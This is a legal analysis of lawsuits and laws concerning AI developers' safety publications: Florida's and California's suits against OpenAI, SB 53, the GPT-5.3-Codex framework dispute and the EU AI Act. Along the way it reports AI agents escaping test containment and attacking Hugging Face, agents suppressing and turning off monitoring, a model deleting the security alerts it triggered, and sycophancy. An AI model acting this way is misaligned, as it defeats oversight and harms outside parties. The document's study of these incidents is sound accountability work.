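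Florida has a better example in a LinkedIn post, where OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". This is a claim about the product, addressed to families, on a subject that matters to them. Florida alleges that the free version did not check ages and that parents received alerts only in limited situations, and only if they had linked their account to their child's. If so, some important protections were not defaults. OpenAI might answer that "helps" is a very weak promise and that "by default" refers to how the model responds to teenagers.

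Florida also uses the LinkedIn post in a separate fraud count. Because fraud requires reliance and damage, Florida alleges in that count that consumers relied on the claim and that minors were harmed. For the deception count, it has to prove only that the post was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment.

OpenAI wrote in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that when given unsafe inputs the model "may generate undesirable content, such as giving advice on committing crimes". Florida cites the sentence as proof that OpenAI had known of the danger for years. Proving this could help the state collect penalties of up to $10,000 for each violation, which it can do only if the violation was wilful, meaning that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

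The complaint's quotation uses an ellipsis in place of an important passage about how OpenAI trained the model to follow users' intentions and why problems remained. OpenAI also wrote in the report that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer requests for prohibited content. OpenAI will want a court to read both passages. They would show that the company worked on the problem, but would not weaken the evidence that it knew about the problem. The report also makes it hard to accuse OpenAI of hiding this danger from everyone, so Florida will probably argue that ordinary users never saw the report.

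Florida repeats the allegation from the *Raine* case that OpenAI cut months of testing for GPT-4o to one week. It compares that testing with OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which the state alleges required extensive evaluation by highly qualified experts and outside auditors for high-risk systems. The state also quotes the company's preparedness team, which later admitted that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

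A framework fits a deception claim more naturally than a negligence claim, where a company's own policy does not set the standard of care. If OpenAI told the public that it tested its models in a certain way but did not, that mismatch is the deception. But Florida paraphrases the framework instead of quoting it, and the framework's details could weaken the state's case. OpenAI's system card rated GPT-4o's overall risk as medium, so a requirement for high-risk systems may not have applied. The framework also dealt with severe dangers such as biological weapons, and a company could cut short its tests for those dangers without telling parents anything false about how its chatbot treats a depressed teenager.

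In a post on sycophancy dated 29 April 2025, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Florida connects this admission to several people who used the model, including Adam Raine. But the post was about one update that OpenAI had released a few days earlier and was already withdrawing, and Adam had died on 11 April, before that update came out. The post is therefore poor evidence about the version Adam used, but good evidence that OpenAI could make its chatbot dangerously agreeable without noticing in time.

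In the deception count, Florida uses these documents and others to allege five misrepresentations or omissions. It says OpenAI falsely assured the public that ChatGPT was safe, that it could carry out complex tasks reliably, that it had human characteristics and that it went through adequate safety testing, and says the company failed to warn of ChatGPT's dangers. The claim about testing seems the easiest to prove if the state can find a clear public statement to compare with the test records. The claim about human characteristics is the most unusual, because Florida treats the chatbot's use of "I" and emotional language as a representation by the company. A judge may doubt that reasonable adults think ChatGPT is a person, though the argument is stronger for young children.

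*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and its dangerous advice to adults. In its defense, OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. This is a better defense against a charge of indifference than against one of deception, because a company can improve a product after misdescribing it.

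### California's case over the Hugging Face intrusion

California's suit is about how OpenAI tests models before release. The July attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents that should have been confined to an isolated research environment. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later investigated the attack.

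California is suing the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, restitution, any profits from the alleged violations and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 100,000 violations by each company, the maximum penalty would be $500 million.

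#### The assurances about monitoring

California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading public claims that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards during testing and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped.

OpenAI's disclosures support parts of this account. The company admitted, for example, that it was not monitoring the model that escaped. Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a report by a group that campaigned over OpenAI's corporate restructuring, adds that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not have to stop. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

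To prove deception, the state still needs the exact wording of each assurance, its date and which models it covered. The lawyers summarise the assurances in the complaint's introduction instead of quoting them. If OpenAI promised to monitor the models that customers use, its failure to monitor an unreleased one would not make that promise false. A promise to monitor all its most capable models, including those in testing, would be much harder to defend.

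Materiality could also be difficult to prove. A person who uses ChatGPT for recipes may not care how OpenAI isolates its experiments, but a bank deciding whether to give OpenAI's agents access to its computers probably would, because the company's ability to control agents in its own laboratory is evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. Hugging Face suffered the attack but was not necessarily a customer OpenAI had misled.

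OpenAI may also argue that its safety posts are contributions to public debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than advertising. In California's leading case on this point, *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a Californian sued Nike under the Unfair Competition Law, alleging that it had made false statements in press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories. The Supreme Court of California ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to likely buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the decision but dismissed the case without settling the question. Under *Kasky*, "we monitor our models during testing" looks like commercial speech, while an argument that governments should regulate AI probably does not.

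#### Incidents and internal policies

California alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A company does not have to publish everything it knows, but a partial list can mislead if readers would reasonably think it is complete. The court will need to know how OpenAI described its list and whether both counts are based on the same definition of an incident.

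OpenAI said the July attack had not affected customer data, Xinhua reports, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The two statements are compatible if each company meant its own customers, but a reader of OpenAI's statement alone could easily conclude that the attack affected no customer data at all.

The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. Breaking an unpublished rule does not by itself mislead anyone, but it becomes deceptive if the company told people that it followed the rule. Not For Private Gain shows how much can depend on the wording of a commitment. OpenAI committed to reviewing its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and potentially updating it. By September 2026 it had not published an update for 17 months, but it could have carried out the review and decided not to change anything.

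#### The nuisance claim

California's public nuisance claim does not require proof that OpenAI misled anyone, because it concerns the danger itself. The California Attorney General's announcement of the suit, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argued that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

Safety publications can still help the state prove that OpenAI knew about the danger. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court upheld nuisance liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for home use while knowing it was hazardous. Lawyers in that case relied partly on advertisements and trade documents many decades old. California similarly points to nearly ten years of OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. The comparison is imperfect because the paint remained on people's walls, while the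 July attack ended.

California therefore has to show that the danger continues, and Boone reports that the state cites two of OpenAI's more recent publications to do so. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned off monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state is using these candid disclosures to argue that a judge needs to intervene.

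#### "Self-serving blog posts"

An attorney general can demand documents before suing, which private plaintiffs generally cannot do. California announced its investigation in September, served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. The state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Johnson (2026) also quotes this passage in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*.

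California dismisses OpenAI's posts as self-serving but also relies on them as evidence against the company. The hearsay rules similarly let an opponent use a company's statements against it, while generally barring the company from offering them in its own favor. The state also wants more than the posts because they contain only what OpenAI decided to tell the public, and investigators need logs and internal messages to check whether that was accurate. OpenAI may reply that seven weeks was a short time to collect those records. It did give the state the figure of more than 80 incidents, which is now one of the most damaging allegations in the complaint.

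#### Whether California is using its frontier AI law

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code section on abating a public nuisance, but not SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI. The remedies Xinhua lists also do not include SB 53's separate penalties, so California does not appear to be suing directly under that law.

SB 53 could still become part of the case. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can base a claim on a violation of another statute. If OpenAI broke a requirement in SB 53, the state could argue that this was also unfair competition. But older law gives the attorney general an advantage, because judges have decades of decisions to guide them, while SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

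#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since July OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions. He also said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

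Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident the most serious. This could help OpenAI argue that its testing was no worse than usual, but that is a weak answer to a deception claim, because if OpenAI promised secure testing and did not provide it, the promise was misleading even if every competitor had the same problem. The improvements since July may persuade a judge that a broad court order is unnecessary, but they do not show that earlier assurances were true.

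The case is in San Francisco Superior Court and is less than three weeks old. California's allegations are unproven, and OpenAI has so far issued a public statement but no legal defence.

### What OpenAI promised in the 2025 restructuring

OpenAI made its most formal safety promises to California a year before the suit. It began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, whose office supervises charitable assets in the state, could have opposed the plan. He agreed not to object, subject to conditions, in a *Memorandum of Understanding* signed on 27 October 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said the concessions would ensure "safety will be prioritized".

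The agreement contains several specific safety terms:

- On safety and security issues, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.
- A safety and security committee of the nonprofit's board has an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. Its chair cannot sit on the company's board.
- The committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
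- OpenAI will continue to take "measures to mitigate risks to teens and others".
- The company will publish a report on its mission at least once a year, and senior staff will be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set similar conditions. It also required the nonprofit's board to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not sit on the company's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

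These promises differ from a blog post because a government agreed to something in return. The attorney general stated in writing that he was relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations, which the company had asserted were true in all material respects, and he reserved all his rights. By contrast, Ramakrishnan's argument that governments relied on AI companies' commitments when they chose not to regulate is open to dispute.

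Some terms are still hard to enforce. OpenAI could satisfy the promise about teenagers by taking almost any new precaution. The rule about what directors may consider is much stricter, but a director who approves a rushed release can usually give a mission-related reason, such as the benefits of the technology. The state would probably need minutes, emails or testimony to prove that money influenced the decision.

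Evidence on whether OpenAI has kept the agreement is mixed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in the *Musk* trial that it had twice formally requested a model delay and that nobody had resisted. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and in September OpenAI had not yet named the second independent director. The public does not know whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes before the July attack. If it did not, the state could question whether the approval right meant much in practice.

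California does not mention the agreement in the caption of its suit. A breach would not by itself prove that OpenAI had deceived consumers, because the company made its promises in the agreement to a regulator. Under its terms, the agreement does not determine either side's rights in other litigation. OpenAI therefore cannot treat the attorney general's decision not to object as approval of how it tests its models, and the state must prove its deception and nuisance claims separately. Any dispute over the agreement would go to San Francisco Superior Court, where California filed its suit.

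## What happens when the law requires the publication?

When the law requires a developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, a state can penalise the developer for breaking its own rules even if the breach didn't hurt or mislead anyone. California introduced this kind of liability with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. In a negligence case, the same framework would only be evidence of what reasonable care required.

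Within six weeks, a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required. No court has ruled on the accusation, and whether it is correct depends largely on how to read one row of a table.

### Who must publish, and what

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company that trains such a model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

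A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The words "comply with" make the company's own policy enforceable. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities could become catastrophic, and the precautions the company takes as a result
- the use of outside assessors
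- security against theft of an unreleased model
- the response to serious incidents
- the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

SB 53 requires the company to describe its approach to each subject but sets no minimum standard. For instance, the company must explain how it approaches outside assessment, but it does not have to hire an assessor.

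The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. If the change follows an accident, a judge who took the *Rigsbee* approach might admit the justification in an injury case while excluding the change itself.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include basic information such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and anything else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, so one card may contain both required and voluntary statements.

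SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A chatbot's effect on one suicidal teenager falls outside this definition, so the law would add little to a case like *Raine*.

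Some of the required documents are confidential. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. An injured person's lawyer could still request them from the developer in discovery, because the exemption does not by itself create a privilege in litigation. A developer may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years.

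### False statements and penalties

SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview because it is not limited to formal reports.

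There is an exception for a statement that was both made in good faith by the developer and reasonable in the circumstances. The exception may well cover an executive who repeats a test result that engineers later find to be wrong. It probably does not cover an executive who sincerely tells reporters that the company ran every required test but never asked the testing team, because her belief was honest but not reasonable.

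This exception covers only statements, so a company that skipped a test its framework required could not rely on it, even if the company honestly believed the test was optional. The company would have to argue that the framework did not require the test.

Under SB 53, a large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it doesn't follow its framework, makes a prohibited statement, or fails to publish or report what the law requires. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law does not explain how to count violations. If a company released a model without a required safeguard and added it 40 days later, a court might find one violation or 40. A single maximum penalty would be at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

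SB 53's penalty section mentions only large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish basic transparency reports and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law provides no penalty if they don't.

SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so injured people can still sue for negligence. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it violated a statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. A victim of an AI-enabled cyberattack might try to invoke this presumption against a developer that violated SB 53. The developer would answer that legislators meant the law to inform the public, not to set a standard for safe design. Both sides could quote the preamble, in which the Legislature described its aim as transparency but added that safety would depend partly on developers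 "taking due care".

The preamble could also help plaintiffs prove industry custom, at least in general terms, because the Legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing and using safety frameworks "an industry best practice".

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as High risk in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing harm on its own initiative, for instance by deceiving its developers or sabotaging research. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

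The dispute is about OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Its main table lists the abilities that would make a model High or Critical, the associated risk, and the safeguards. In the High cybersecurity row, the requirement for misalignment safeguards is in the safeguards column, while the words OpenAI relies on are in the risk column.

| Passage | Reading that favours the Midas Project | Reading that favours OpenAI |
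|---|---|---|
| Safeguards column: requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment" | Every model rated High in cybersecurity needs them if the company uses it widely | The requirement applies only to the risk described in the next column |
| Risk column: describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | This explains why the safeguards matter | This is a condition, so a model without such autonomy does not need the safeguards |
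| Separate table, row on long-range autonomy: requires a misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any main category | This already covers models with both abilities, so the cybersecurity rule must cover more | OpenAI was worried about the combination of the two abilities |

OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both abilities, and promised to clarify this in future versions.

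The Midas Project has the better textual argument. The safeguards column limits one safeguard to external deployment and another to large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI knew how to write a condition there, but it did not mention autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading is still plausible. The column's heading, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", suggests that each safeguard answers a particular risk, and the only misalignment risk described in that row involves autonomy. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post published soon after OpenAI issued the framework, gives some support to both sides. The post says that the High cybersecurity rating requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but qualifies this with "probably". It is useful evidence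 because it was published long before anyone had a reason to argue about GPT-5.3-Codex.

#### Why the model's autonomy matters on either reading

Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI might have been able to comply by showing that the model was not very autonomous. Under the framework, the company can argue that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient because, for example, the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. But OpenAI would have had to make that case in a safeguards report before widespread internal use. On OpenAI's own reading, it needed no such report unless the model had long-range autonomy. The choice between the two readings therefore matters most if nobody can tell how autonomous the model was.

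OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer terminal tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in those tests and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

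The card contains evidence for both positions. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks at least once in 16 attempts, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one exercise, the model found a key in a log and used it to delete the security alerts it had triggered. But the simulated networks had fewer defences and distractions than real ones, and the model solved none of the challenges in a harder set run by the security company Irregular.

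In the passage most damaging to OpenAI, the company says it monitored internal use of the model only after the fact and concedes that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading, the attorney general could quote that concession to show that OpenAI had not met the requirement. OpenAI would then need other evidence, such as its autonomy tests.

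### How a court might read a company's own rules

Under California law, if a contract is still unclear after a court has tried other ways of interpreting it, the court should read it against whoever caused the uncertainty. This reasoning applies well to a safety framework, since OpenAI wrote the table and could have fixed it before the release. But a framework is not a contract, and no other party negotiated it or paid for it.

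A permit may be a closer comparison. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. County of Los Angeles* (2013), the Ninth Circuit interpreted a stormwater permit much as it would a contract. It started with the plain language and the structure of the whole document, and would have considered outside evidence only if the language was ambiguous. The court rejected the county's argument that its own monitoring results could not prove a violation, partly because that reading would have made the monitoring rules pointless. A judge who used this method would give little weight to what OpenAI says it privately intended. Emails or drafts from April 2025 that discussed the autonomy condition would be much better evidence than a note published on the day of the release.

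OpenAI could reasonably argue that a penalty would be unfair, since courts are reluctant to impose one under a rule that did not give clear notice of what it required. That argument usually protects people from a government's unclear drafting, so it is less persuasive when the defendant wrote the rule.

A second defence is that the framework gives OpenAI's staff a lot of discretion. The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it advises whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leaders can reject its recommendations. If the group considered the model's autonomy and recorded its reasons, a court might find that the company followed its procedure even if the conclusion was doubtful. But discretion to judge a model's abilities does not obviously extend to deciding what the safeguards column means.

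OpenAI could not easily treat the note in the system card as an amendment. If the note materially changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework within 30 days, and it had still not published an update by September. The note may be more useful as a defense against an accusation of lying. OpenAI improved its chances under the good-faith exception by disclosing the problem and its interpretation, but that exception does not apply to the separate accusation that it broke the framework.

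The attorney general would also have to identify the framework that OpenAI adopted to comply with SB 53, because developers can separate their legal commitments from their voluntary ones. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. A promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is not enforceable as part of the statutory framework, although a false statement about it may still be unlawful.

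### What has happened since

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed.

In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). At that level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

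On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a different model, Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and described monitoring and isolation measures that would let development continue safely. It also said OpenAI had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High.

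A partial pause may not be the halt that the framework describes, but the wording gives OpenAI several possible answers. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra was Critical until September. The requirement to halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" suitable safeguards, and the framework does not say that it must publish them or get anyone else's approval. An investigator would want to know when OpenAI wrote those specifications and whether, before they were ready, it kept training Astra despite evidence pointing to Critical. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, which is harder to enforce than a promise because it is only a prediction.

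The Hugging Face attack also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The closest category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

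In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It proposed defining a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI had once opposed the law and was the first major AI company to request changes to it.

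### New York and federal law

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York largely followed it. Its legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

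| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duty of large developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
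| State bodies involved | Attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Because the deadline is shorter, a New York report will often contain a company's first impressions, written before engineers have established the cause. If the company later tells a court something different, its opponent may be able to use the early report to challenge the new account.

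Congress does not appear to have passed any law that displaces SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt, a clause in the annual defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress left the clause out. In December, President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains enforceable unless Congress displaces it or a court strikes it down.

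SB 53 also lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's, if California's Office of Emergency Services approves one that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it would violate the California law.

The Constitution is another possible obstacle. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a separate California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The case has since reached an appeals court, where the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, joined a brief defending the law. SB 53 is less vulnerable to the trade secrets argument because it allows redactions, but a broad ruling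 against compulsory disclosure could still weaken it.

### Are a company's own rules worth enforcing?

Critics object that SB 53 lets companies write their own rules. No state official has to approve a framework, and the law does not require an independent audit. Johnston told Nolan that a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed, and not violate it or lie about it. He considered these requirements very easy to meet, which made the alleged violation "especially embarrassing". The vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues found in most frameworks also leave the attorney general little to enforce.

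Companies can also relax a framework that becomes inconvenient. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. The conditions include announcing the change publicly and finding that it would not meaningfully increase overall risk. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that commitments tend to give way when they conflict with a release, citing GPT-5.3-Codex as an example.

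Even a promise that a developer writes for itself can be enforced once it is published. If a developer promises two weeks of testing and its logs show only one, the attorney general does not need to prove that a reasonable company would have tested for longer, that the missing week caused an injury or that any consumer was misled, so the case is much easier to make than one for negligence. The duty to justify material changes also makes it harder for a developer to weaken a promise quietly.

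An employee who has seen the test logs is probably better placed than any outsider to notice a broken promise. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report their company to the attorney general and reasonably believe it has broken the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and generally must share the reports with directors and officers every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

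This system works best for promises that include a number, a date or a named test. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows that enforcement is much harder when a company leaves a key condition unclear and has no reliable way to measure whether a model meets it.

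## How does European law treat these records?

Under EU law, the European Commission can demand safety records that a developer has not published, and can fine the developer for managing risks badly or giving misleading answers. An injured person will soon be able to ask a court to order the developer to disclose the tests behind a system card. If the developer disobeys, the court will presume that its product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

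The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which it began enforcing against developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The injured person's rights come from the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. No ruling under either law has yet addressed an AI developer's safety publications.

### What developers must tell the AI Office

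The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Unlike SB 53, the AI Act requires the company's approach to work reasonably well.

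The Act is vague about how to meet these duties, so independent experts drafted a more detailed guide, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out ten commitments on safety and security. Signing is optional, but a provider that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The drafters stated that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

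A signatory must write a safety and security framework that explains:

- when during development it will run extra tests
- which levels of risk it will accept, and why
- what safeguards it will need at each level, and when it expects its models to get there
- who in the company is responsible for each risk.

The company must also write a model report for each model it releases in the EU. The report must justify releasing the model and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It includes test results, safeguards, any reports by outside evaluators, and a specification of how the company intends the model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec is such a specification, so it now helps OpenAI meet a regulatory commitment.

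The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sees much more than the public does.

| Record | What the public gets | What the AI Office gets from a signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | A summary, if publication is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The full text, within five business days of the company's approving it |
| Model report | A summary on the same condition, with sensitive details removed | The full report, normally by the release date |
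| Test transcripts | Whatever the company chooses to publish | At least five random samples from each relevant evaluation, and more on request |
| Serious incidents | Whatever the company chooses to publish | A first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The samples matter because a score depends on how someone graded the answers. If a company reports that its model refused 95% of dangerous requests, an official can read the sample exchanges and judge whether they were refusals.

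A developer may prefer to write one framework for both Europe and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for this, based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53. But California's attorney general might then be able to enforce a commitment the developer made to satisfy the AI Office.

### How the Commission sets a fine

*Article 101* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of up to €600 million. For a developer with a turnover of €300 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €9 million.

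The Commission must show that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. A framework can help by showing which risks the company had considered. But the Commission must still find a breach of the Act, because breaking the Code is not itself an offence.

Supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" is a separate ground for a fine, as is ignoring a request for documents. A company could therefore manage its risks adequately and still be fined for describing them badly to the regulator. Article 101 has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53, although an honest mistake by a company that took care would presumably not be negligent.

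When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made under the Code. Article 101 does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treated them as a possible mitigating factor, which gives companies a reason to sign. This approach should help a signatory that followed its framework but still fell short of the Act. It is hard to see why a signatory that ignored its framework should get the same reduction.

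### The powers now in force

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026), a year after they began to apply. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, lists powers to request documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks and impose fines. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) describes this as the first public mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

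The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, can give officials far more access to a model than outside testers normally get. Officials can ask for the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and can tell the company to switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach, before it opens formal proceedings.

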